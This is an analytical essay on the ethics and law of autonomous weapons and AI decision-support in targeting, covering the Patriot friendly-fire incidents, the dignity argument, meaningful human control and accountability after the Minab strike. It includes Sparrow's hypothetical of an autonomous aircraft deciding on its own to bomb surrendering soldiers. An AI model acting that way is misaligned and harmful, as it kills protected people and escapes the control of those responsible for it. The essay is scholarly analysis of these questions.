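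On the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the British inquiry believed that the aircraft's identification equipment, which answers a radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had probably lost power. The equipment had seemed to the crew to be working.

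The software's criteria made the mistake easier to make because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. FlightGlobal reports that vital communications equipment for the battery was still on its way to the Gulf, so its newly trained operators were working largely alone.

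The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

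By most accounts, the battery's crew decided to fire. The press reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this seems to have meant that it was cut off from headquarters. The first shootdown therefore looks more like an error by a human-machine team, in which people approved a wrong label.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give officers a second look. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker then found a US Navy F/A-18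 instead of a ballistic missile.

In principle, people could have prevented this by leaving the launchers on standby, switching modes, halting the engagement or aborting the missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort after launch. Hawley considers that judgement unfair hindsight. The power to abort is of little use to someone who doesn't realise there is anything to stop. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the order would make a launcher fire, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18.

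US Central Command gave a simpler account, that the battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Hawley's account is probably better, since he studied the shootdowns for the Army and explains how the order led to the launch. But the official review found there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

That review came from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine threatening missiles and no missile did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances for one to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With two million such chances, an error rate of one in a million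 would be enough to produce two shootdowns.

The panel concluded that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support this. It also called for better data sharing between air-defence systems and repairs to the identification equipment, which was already well known to perform poorly in exercises.

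Hawley agrees that the crews trusted the software too much, but doubts that supervision will fix the problem. People are bad at staying alert for hours while watching a machine that rarely requires them to act. An Army general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley thinks that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that there may be no one who can reliably supervise a complex system.

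This suggests that letting operators decide whether to fire, as semi-automatic mode does, will help more than adding another person to watch the screen. But it did not save the Tornado, and a ballistic missile may arrive too quickly for operators to decide. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took that decision away from the Patriot units. They hit no more friendly aircraft during the invasion, but they also launched no more missiles, and fortunately Iraq fired no more at them.

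### Could autonomous weapons be more careful than people?

Human soldiers also make terrible mistakes, and some commit crimes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin therefore argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. Soldiers sometimes shoot too early because they fear for their lives, or kill out of anger or revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so an army can program it to hold its fire until the evidence is strong. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property without need.

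Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed shot against rules taken from the law of war and blocks any that would break them. A rule against shooting people who surrender is easy to write, but the governor can apply it only if other software recognises the surrender. AI has become far better at interpreting images since 2010, so this objection is weaker than it was. But no public test appears to show how reliably a small drone can recognise surrender from above, through smoke, while someone is trying to fool it.

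The argument about anger and revenge has some force. WGCU reports that Ukrainian civilians describe being hunted by drones as they shop or go to school, and people control those drones. A machine with Arkin's governor would not attack a shopper. But an army that has its pilots attack civilians has little reason to install the governor, and it could instead load a target profile that matches civilians.

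The US government argued more broadly in its 2018 paper that autonomy could protect civilians through self-destruct devices, better awareness of where civilians are, better estimates of a weapon's effects, more accurate targeting and less need to fire in self-defence. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the United States repeated the general point in a paper for the CCW conference of November 2026, arguing that weapons with autonomous functions, used appropriately, can pose less risk to civilians than weapons without them. It gave this as a reason not to adopt new prohibitions.

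Most of the real examples in the 2018 paper don't involve a machine choosing the target. American aircraft bombed the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is excellent evidence for precision guidance, but people chose the bridge. Software that searches video for civilians helps people make decisions. A robot that scouts ahead of a patrol can give soldiers time to hold their fire, even if someone steers it by remote control.

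The closest example is the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that releases submunitions with sensors that detect and attack armoured vehicles. It very likely endangers fewer civilians than scattering unguided bomblets over the same field. But unguided bomblets are a much cruder weapon, and the paper gives no measured rate of civilian harm for either.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare an autonomous weapon with what people actually achieve, including people who are tired, frightened or badly trained, not with an ideal soldier. Comparing it with an unguided bomb would understate what people can do, because a pilot can have a good camera and terminal guidance too. So the most informative comparison is between two similar drones on the same kind of mission, with a person choosing the target for only one of them.

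An army could first test autonomous drones against piloted ones in exercises, with actors who surrender, carry tools that look like rifles and try to trick the software. The testers would need to count both wrong attacks and the real targets each kind of drone missed, since a drone could avoid harming civilians by never firing. They would also need to count all attacks, because a drone that kills fewer civilians per strike can still kill more in total if it strikes more often. Suppose piloted drones kill 2 civilians per 100 strikes and autonomous ones kill 1. If the army flies 1,000 strikes with piloted drones but 3,000 with autonomous ones, because they don't need pilots, civilian deaths rise from 20 to 30.

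Public data from real wars do not show whether semi-autonomous drones are more dangerous per attack than other drones. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. That figure combines semi-autonomous drones with other drones and does not include the number of strikes, so it cannot be used to compare them.

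Ukraine's former defence minister said that no civilians had died in the country's tests of autonomous weapons in Crimea, but did not say how many strikes there had been. Even if this is true, 30 strikes without a civilian death would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10% of such strikes kill civilians. Armies also do not publish reliable civilian death rates for strikes in which humans chose the target, since they often dispute who died and keep the video secret.

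## Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill?

Some people would object to using autonomous drones even if a fair test showed that they killed fewer civilians than piloted ones. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey the law and save lives overall. If it is, no technical improvement could justify using such weapons against anyone, including enemy soldiers.

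This objection becomes more important as the technology improves. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that campaigners who oppose these weapons because software cannot tell civilians from fighters will lose their argument if software becomes able to do so. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first.

### The dignity argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

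1. Whoever decides to kill a person must be able to grasp what a human life is.
2. When an autonomous weapon attacks a person, its software makes that decision.
3. Software cannot grasp what a human life is.
4. So an attack on a person by an autonomous weapon wrongs that person, even if the person is a lawful target and the weapon makes no mistake.

Heyns defends the first premise by arguing that a human being should have to make the decision and live with the consequences of each death. "Machines lack morality and mortality," he writes. Human Rights Watch (2025) adds that the algorithms reduce people to "data points". The target also loses the chance to appeal to an attacker's humanity, as Sharkey (2018) notes in a survey of these arguments.

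The third premise is plainly true of current drones. It is harder to judge for more capable software, since a chatbot can already write movingly about death. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that people understand the value of another life because they have one themselves, with projects they care about and a death they fear. A machine that behaved perfectly would still lack this. But Lim (2019) argues in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that machines may one day gain the relevant capacities, and that human emotion can get in the way of treating people with respect.

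The second premise is the weakest. An artillery shell does not grasp the value of life either, and few people think that shelling soldiers violates their dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises this objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016), although he supports a ban. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If an autonomous weapon is a tool like these, the officer who launched it made the decision to kill.

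Skerker and colleagues answer that the soldier does the targeting, not the gun. On their account, soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked in return for permission to attack. But they give up that right only to beings that can have duties towards them. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon hands the targeting to software, which cannot have such duties, and the enemy never agreed to that. Similarly, a client who shows her papers to an accountant has not allowed the accountant to send them to another firm.

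This deals with the shell but not the mine, since nobody targets the particular person who steps on a mine. Anyone who makes the dignity argument therefore has to reject mines that kill people too. Heyns is consistent in accepting this, and he counts the lack of a human decision among the reasons states banned landmines.

The comparison with the accountant also has a weakness, because the client could agree to the second firm. If autonomous weapons were better at sparing the wounded, soldiers on both sides might well agree to face them. Skerker and colleagues would say that nobody can give up a right to a machine, but the soldiers would only have to agree that enemy officers may use one. The three philosophers offer their account mainly to explain why people recoil from these weapons. They do not say whether this objection outweighs the lives such weapons might save, and one of them admits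 to finding death by robot no worse than death by terrorist.

Sparrow responds differently. He allows that the weapon may be only a tool, but argues that choosing it treats the enemy like vermin. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime, even though it causes no suffering, because it expresses contempt for the dead person. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared attitudes, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots licensed to kill people. He concedes that relying on such attitudes makes the case against these weapons much weaker than critics might like. If the public got used to the weapons, as it has to others, the wrong would shrink or disappear.

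Some objections to the dignity argument are less convincing. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) points out that if a weapon can switch modes, outsiders cannot tell whether it has violated anyone's dignity. That would make a ban hard to enforce, but an act can be wrong even if nobody detects it, such as secretly betraying a friend. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* suggests that a quick, precise death may offend dignity less than a slow one. This is a reason to use accurate weapons, whether a person or a machine aims them.

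Sharkey also supports a ban but thinks the argument from dignity works best alongside others, because people disagree widely about what dignity means. Some think all killing in war violates it. Sharkey relied more on the limits of the technology, but that was in 2018, when software was far worse at interpreting a scene. Rosert and Sauer's worry about arguments from technical limits now looks well founded.

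The dignity argument seems to identify a real loss. A person choosing whom to attack at least has the chance to think about that human being and hold back. But the argument doesn't show how much that chance matters if preserving it means other people die.

### If machines killed fewer innocents

The argument for autonomous weapons is that an army should choose, among the lawful ways to achieve a military goal, the one that kills the fewest innocent people. If autonomous weapons would kill fewer than soldiers would, then refusing to use them would be wrong. This argument is consequentialist, meaning it judges a choice by its results.

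Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, quote the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who complains that dignity arguments would prohibit autonomous weapons even if the weapons reduced civilian casualties. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the same worry as a choice between "moral purity" and less actual harm. The worry is serious because the dignity argument protects the person under attack, who is often a fighter, and bystanders may be harmed as a result.

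Whether machines kill fewer innocent people is a factual question, but there isn't enough public data to answer it. Schwarz and Renic show how easily enthusiasm leads people to rely on weak evidence instead. One of Heller's figures for machine recognition, nearly 95%, came from a promotional video for a scanner that looks for hidden weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

Even with good data, the argument would need a standard for comparison, and Sparrow thinks the human record is the wrong one. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse it by saying that others kill three. Sparrow is right about negligence, but some civilians die even when everyone takes care. A commander who knowingly picks the method that kills more civilians needs a very good reason.

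The comparison also treats human failings as fixed. Enemark observes in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* that if soldiers began to behave worse, a worse machine would pass the test. An army also usually has options beyond the two being compared, such as training its soldiers better, giving them the machine's sensors but leaving the decision to them, or calling off the attack.

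Some defenders of robotic weapons add that civilians might prefer them to ground troops. Sparrow replies that this preference is hardly consent, because the same army is threatening the civilians with both.

Counting civilian deaths per attack leaves out other moral concerns. Heyns warned that fewer people might die in each war but more in total, if leaders went to war more readily. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, asks who would bear the risk, and recalls the First Matabele War of 1893, in which the side with Maxim guns massacred opponents armed with spears. Mercy towards enemy soldiers also matters. Enemark notes that soldiers sometimes spare an enemy whom the rules allow them to kill. A machine that simply followed those rules would kill everyone they allowed it to kill.

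### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Many people ask for meaningful human control. They think a machine may sometimes choose a target, but that the death toll isn't all that matters. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have tried to say what such control requires. Their first condition, *tracking*, is that the whole system, including its people, responds to the relevant human reasons for and against an attack. If the presence of children is a reason not to strike, the system must behave differently when children are present. The second, *tracing*, is that the system's actions trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

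In the Minab strike, a person approved the target that the decision-support system put forward, yet control seems to have failed on both conditions. Everyone involved presumably had a reason not to bomb a school, but the system did not track that reason, because signs that the building had become a school never affected the target list. The strike traces back to people, but apparently not to anyone who understood how the software, database and reviewers worked together, since some staff relied on Maven for a check it did not make.

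Autonomous weapons vary in how well they meet the tracking and tracing conditions. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea responds fairly well to the crew's reasons, and a well-trained crew knows what will happen when they switch it on. The Patriot that shot down the F/A-18 failed the tracing condition, because the officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not realise that one would fire. The Harpy fails the tracking condition. Enemark points out that it has limits on time and area but is apparently not designed to break off if people come near the radar it is attacking.

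A human-machine team therefore does not always meet the two conditions better than an autonomous weapon does. This is the conditions' main strength, since they test what a person's involvement achieves. But both can be met to different degrees, and neither sets a minimum. The tracking condition also has to specify morally good reasons, because a drone that carries out a commander's wish to kill civilians tracks that commander's reasons. People disagree about which reasons are morally good.

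Writers also disagree about when someone must exercise control. *Meaningful human command* (2023) emphasises directives that commanders give in advance. Enemark asks for more, including time to override the AI and a design that doesn't let someone hand over target selection just by flipping a switch. Advance directives could satisfy both conditions for the ship's gun, where little is likely to change after activation. They work less well for a drone that spends an hour over a town. They will not satisfy anyone who accepts the dignity argument, because even a commander who foresees every kind of target has not considered the particular person who dies.

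### Is approving a target a decision?

Human-machine teams are supposed to avoid that problem, because a person approves each target. Schwarz and Renic doubt that this approval always amounts to a decision. They cite operators who approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a rhythm of "Accept, Accept, Accept".

Approving a proposal is a real decision if the person could have refused for a reason of their own, as a judge can after reading the evidence for a search warrant. By that test, the officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target Lavender proposed decided almost nothing about the man concerned. Whoever set the minimum score for targets decided much more, but without considering any particular man.

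If this is right, the dignity argument also counts against the fastest human-machine teams. Anyone who objects to an autonomous drone because nobody thought about the victim has the same reason to object when an operator approves a strike with a click, without thinking about the victim.

Quickly approving a machine's target differs from firing at coordinates supplied by another person, as gunners have always done, because that person had usually looked at the target or had a report from someone who had. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler compares trusting an algorithm without question to ordering fire on an unverified report. He warns that layers of computation and confidence scores can work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that an attack was technically authorised and not their own choice.

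Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people should think of themselves as handlers of autonomous weapons, much as soldiers handle dogs. A handler trains with the animal, learns when not to rely on it, and answers for what it does. Wood also notes that a system that strikes less reliably can be more ethical if it holds back because civilians are near. The comparison is useful, but a handler who approves 80 targets an hour has little chance to use what they know about the system.

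### Moral injury

Moral injury is the damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. People might expect autonomous weapons to reduce it, because fewer soldiers would have to feel that they killed someone if the weapon chose the target.

In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) argues that this may be wrong. A "centaur" here is a human-machine team. Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks people can become morally "enmeshed" with the machines they fight beside, and so feel responsible for what the machines do. Bomb-disposal crews in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, sometimes held funerals for them, and on rare occasions risked their own lives to protect them.

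Alexander also draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible, and others would find it strange if he didn't. The officer who launches an autonomous weapon that kills a child may feel much the same, even if a court finds no fault.

The argument is plausible but untested. Its only data on combat stress come from crews of remotely piloted drones. One study found no significant difference in mental-health diagnosis rates between these crews and pilots who fly in the aircraft, while other studies found higher rates among drone crews. But drone crews choose their targets and often watch them closely before and after a strike. An officer whose autonomous weapon sends back no video may never learn whom it killed. The evidence therefore applies better to people who approve strikes than to people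 who launch autonomous weapons, and it may not apply well even to approvers, who may see only a dot on a map.

Armies may have good reason to want officers who feel something when they kill. Heyns wants someone to bear the burden of each death, partly because this gives people a reason to avoid killing. But putting that burden on a junior officer who had 20 seconds and no way to check does little good. That officer may suffer for a mistake that others made almost inevitable, while the people who decided how fast the officer had to work feel much less.

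### Dirty hands

Filler thinks AI can leave a commander with dirty hands whether or not they use it. Someone has dirty hands when they do wrong to prevent something worse, and they remain guilty even if the choice was justified. A commander who lets a machine decide may be abandoning a duty to judge, but one who refuses AI that could reasonably be expected to spare civilians accepts avoidable deaths for the sake of "moral safety".

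It is fair to criticize a commander for refusing to use the AI only if the commander has good grounds to think it would do better. Filler describes an option that is more precise but less proven, and refusing an unproven weapon may be prudent. Filler also holds that it is unethical to use a system one cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand, and that a simpler, more predictable system can be preferable. So the dilemma arises mainly for systems that have passed realistic tests.

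Commanders can also use AI without letting it choose whom to kill. A tool that checks target lists against public maps, for example, chooses no targets, so wanting to avoid moral blame would be a weak reason to refuse it. A commander who used such a tool but insisted that a person choose each target would get much of the benefit and avoid most of the moral objection.

### People and objects

The ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly, but would allow some that target military objects. Its president and the UN secretary-general call the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

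One reason to draw the line there is that a target profile for people has to reduce them to features such as a body shape or a rifle. Enemark argues that a sensor may detect the rifle but cannot judge who is carrying it or why. A profile for a tank describes a machine, and treating a machine as an object demeans no one. The tank's crew can also climb out and leave the target behind, which a soldier on foot cannot do.

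If it is wrong for someone to die without any human having considered them, this seems as true of a tank's crew as of a soldier in a trench. Anti-tank weapons often work by killing the crew, so it is hard to call those deaths a side effect of attacking the tank. An object's appearance also doesn't always show whether its crew can still fight. Sparrow describes a warship so badly holed that everyone aboard is busy keeping it afloat. The ship is no longer a threat, but it may look the same on radar as it did before it was hit.

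It may still make sense for a treaty to distinguish between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects, because inspectors can check what a weapon's software is trained to recognise more easily than how much danger it poses to crews and bystanders. Morally, though, it matters more whether anyone is in or near the target. An autonomous interceptor that destroys an uncrewed drone over an empty field kills nobody, so the dignity argument does not apply. As armies replace crewed vehicles with uncrewed ones, more targets will have nobody inside.

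## Who is responsible for an unlawful killing?

People who accept in principle that a machine may choose targets may still want a person held responsible when it kills civilians. Some philosophers think that with an autonomous weapon there may be no one to hold responsible. Lawyers can usually name several people who might be, but convicting any of them is hard, and it can be just as hard when a human approved the target.

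### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper on learning machines in general. People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. A program that keeps learning after release changes its own behaviour, so its maker can no longer predict what it will do, and its operator may be unable to correct it in time. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

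Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes attack the wrong people, and blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who launched the aircraft did not choose the target and could not control the choice. The aircraft did choose, but nobody can punish it because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone be held responsible for the deaths.

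The drones now attacking vehicles in Ukraine are much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft. They match pictures and do not weigh the burden of taking prisoners. An army can also freeze a drone's software before launch so that it doesn't learn in flight. This removes the main reason Matthias gives for machines being unpredictable, though the software may still fail in unfamiliar conditions.

### Does the commander accept the risk?

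The usual reply is that whoever launches the weapon takes on the risk. Filler argues that a commander who authorises an autonomous system delegates the execution of the attack but keeps responsibility for it. A navy captain still loses her command if her crew negligently hits another ship while she is asleep. *Meaningful human command* quotes Australian doctrine, which likewise lists responsibility and accountability among the things a commander has, rather than the things a commander does.

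Filler adds that the law requires commanders to be able to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, but doesn't require the weapon to have intentions. On this view, unpredictability is a reason to blame the commander who used the weapon anyway, whereas Matthias treated it as an excuse. Civil courts reason similarly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that people must foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. Someone who deploys a system known to act unpredictably can't escape liability by saying that nobody predicted a particular act.

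This answers much of Sparrow's argument, but the sleeping captain shows the limit of the answer. She loses her job because of her position, but would go to prison only if she were personally at fault. Suppose careful tests show that a weapon errs once in 10,000 uses, an officer launches it over an almost empty desert, and it kills a family in the only car for miles. The officer took a reasonable risk and committed no crime. People accept the same result as an accident when a well-aimed shell goes astray. The gap in responsibility is more troubling in Sparrow's case, where a human pilot who did the same thing would be a murderer.

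Another answer is to assign responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties every AI system, including autonomous weapons, to an identified legal person. Either scheme would help victims find someone to claim compensation from. Accepting responsibility would also give a person a strong reason to demand better tests, as long as they were free to refuse. But criminal courts do not convict people for agreeing to take responsibility, so these schemes are better suited to compensating victims or dismissing the responsible person than to imprisoning anyone.

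### Prosecuting an individual

A mistaken strike on civilians can break the law of war without being a war crime, because a war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Three officers might each order a strike on a school with a different state of mind. The first knows the building is a school, which lawyers would call intent. The second knows the target file is ten years old and suspects that the building's use has changed, but orders the strike anyway, which they would call recklessness. The third never thinks about the file's age, which they would call negligence.

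All courts would convict an officer who knew the target was civilian, but they disagree about one who was reckless. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* takes the narrower view, based on the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Its war-crimes article covers "intentionally" directing attacks at civilian objects, and on this reading even gross negligence is not enough. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites authorities for a broader test. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, and the ICRC's study of customary law also includes recklessness. The US military generally reads "willfully" as deliberate, so a reckless officer might be guilty of a war crime under the broader test but not under the US reading.

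An officer who was merely negligent has probably not committed a war crime under any of these tests. Failing to verify a target breaches the duty to take precautions. That breach is not a war crime by itself, but it can be evidence of one. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) argues that a gross failure to check may show that the attackers consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

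In a human-machine team, prosecutors can examine what the approving officer saw and chose not to check. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon never sees the target, so prosecutors have to prove what that officer knew about the weapon and the area at launch. This is easy if the officer sent it over a crowded market with a target profile for "person", but much harder if the officer knew only that there was a 5% chance of something going wrong. That knowledge falls far short of what the Rome Statute generally requires, which is awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events.

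US military law has no list of war crimes, so American prosecutors have to charge ordinary offences such as murder, which fit a targeting decision badly. According to Just Security, dereliction of duty is a more realistic charge. The prosecution would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew of it or should have known, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. That could cover an analyst who skipped a required check or an officer who launched a drone without setting its time limit. The charge does not cover civilian officials or contractors, and it seems minor for the deaths of over a hundred children.

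### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that a military commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. An article in Just Security describes a test that is harder to prove, under which the superior must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. The statute applies that test only to civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, so military commanders are somewhat easier to convict than the article suggests.

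Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one. If an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target and nobody involved was reckless, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The same can happen with human-machine teams if a commander gives reviewers so little time that each of them is careless but none is reckless. That commander is less likely to be convicted on this charge than one whose soldiers shoot prisoners.

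It may be better to charge such a commander directly. Kumar cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who argue that many supposed mistakes come from failures in the system that people could have identified and predicted. A general who reads that reviewers miss half the errors and then orders another thousand strikes at the same pace personally knows the risk. So does one who keeps launching a weapon after learning that it confuses buses with trucks.

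### Claims against the state

A claim against a state is easier to prove because it generally doesn't require evidence of what any individual was thinking. The claimant must show that the state's armed forces carried out the attack and that the attack broke the state's legal obligations. A state is as responsible for a drone its forces launched as for a shell they fired, so there is hardly any gap in state responsibility. A state that has broken its obligations owes full reparation, which Kumar says includes compensation and rehabilitation, and it must investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute.

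The United States partly disputes when a mistaken attack is unlawful, holding that the mistake does not make it so if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. In a human-machine team, a court can ask whether the approving officer's belief was reasonable. With an autonomous weapon, nobody had a belief about the particular target, so the court would have to examine the officer's beliefs about the weapon instead.

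The bigger difficulty is getting a court to rule. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States settled in 1996, paying $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability, so the court never ruled on who was right.

### Suing the manufacturer

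Relatives of the people on Flight 655 also sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that US law bars claims arising from combat, including claims against the companies. The Supreme Court had already shielded military contractors from liability in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

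A claimant who got past these barriers would still have to prove that a defect caused the death. An autonomous weapon's maker is more vulnerable to this claim, because the software chose the object and a wrong choice looks like a defect. The maker could answer that the army picked the target profile and sent the weapon somewhere unsuitable. A decision-support company has an easier defence, since a person approved the strike and the government supplied the data. Palantir has already made the point about data in connection with Minab.

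The Asser Institute says that platforms like Maven can flag old data and prompt users to check it. If so, an army that fails to set them up properly has broken the duty to take precautions. But officials told Bloomberg that staff wrongly expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the Institute's claim. The settings in use that day would show whether the software lacked the warning, the army had left it off, or somebody ignored it.

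### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. The operator protects the system and its designers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash.

A civilian case shows how this can happen. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. The driver had reportedly been watching a television programme and shared the blame, but the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving and relied on one person to stay alert through hours of tedious monitoring. The Army officer who faced a reprimand after a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 was in a similar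 position.

Human-machine teams are especially prone to this because there is always a person who pressed the button. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that the human in the loop may have no real role, and that focusing on the final decision distracts from earlier stages such as preparing the data. Filler notes that senior leaders can claim they knew too little about the system to be at fault.

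Responsibility can also be spread among so many people that nobody seems guilty. Suppose one person fails to update a record, another builds a tool that hides the record's age, a third cuts the staff who would have checked it, and a fourth approves the strike. All four were careless, but a criminal court judges each person's state of mind separately and can't combine their carelessness into one person's recklessness. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) calls this diffusion of responsibility a risk factor in its own right. That seems correct, because someone who thinks others are checking has less reason to check.

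### A bus mistaken for a truck

Suppose software labels a bus as a military truck, and a missile kills the thirty farm workers on board.

In a human-machine team, an analyst accepts the software's label for a target, such as "military truck, 91%", and an officer approves the strike after 15 seconds. If the officer's screen showed people with bags climbing into the truck, prosecutors could argue that the officer knew it was carrying civilians or accepted the risk that it was. If the screen showed only a labeled dot on a map, they could probably prove carelessness at most. They would do better to investigate whoever decided that an officer could approve a strike with only that information and 15 seconds to review it.

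Now suppose an officer sends an autonomous weapon to search the same road for two hours. Tests have shown that its software mistakes 2% of buses for trucks, and 50 buses are due to pass. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misreads at least one of them is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

An officer who knows both numbers and launches anyway is reckless by almost any definition. One who has only read that the software correctly identifies 98% of buses may honestly think the risk is small. If the test report never reached the officer, prosecutors should look for whoever withheld it. And if this bus had an unusual roof rack that no reasonable test would have included, perhaps nobody committed a crime, although the state might still owe compensation.

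| | Human-machine team | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Person closest to the strike | The approving officer, if they saw signs of passengers and went ahead | The launching officer, if they knew that buses used the road and that the software misread them |
| Commander | If they knew reviewers had no time to catch such errors | If they kept using the weapon despite bad test results |
| Developer or tester | If they hid known labelling errors | If they hid known recognition errors |
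| Records needed | The images and warnings on the screen, how long the officer looked, and who set the pace | The software version, target profile, match threshold, area and time limits, last sensor images, and test results with a list of who read them |

Investigators can copy a human-machine team's records from a server, but they may be able to recover an autonomous weapon's records only if its computer survives, as one did in Zaporizhzhia. An army that wants to investigate its own strikes can at least keep an exact copy of the software in each weapon it launches and test it on pictures of similar buses.

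### After Minab

The school strike in Minab is the first big test of these rules for a human-machine team that used Maven. In April 2026 more than 100 US-based experts in international law said that the strike probably broke the law of war and could be a war crime if the people responsible were reckless. In September the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

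The mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack, which did not require it to conclude that anyone had wanted to hit a school. According to Reuters, it found that the failures went beyond negligence because the United States attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction, and its report is not binding, though it could help a later case in an international court, according to Hindustan Times. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission urged the United States to pay full compensation and called for independent investigations.

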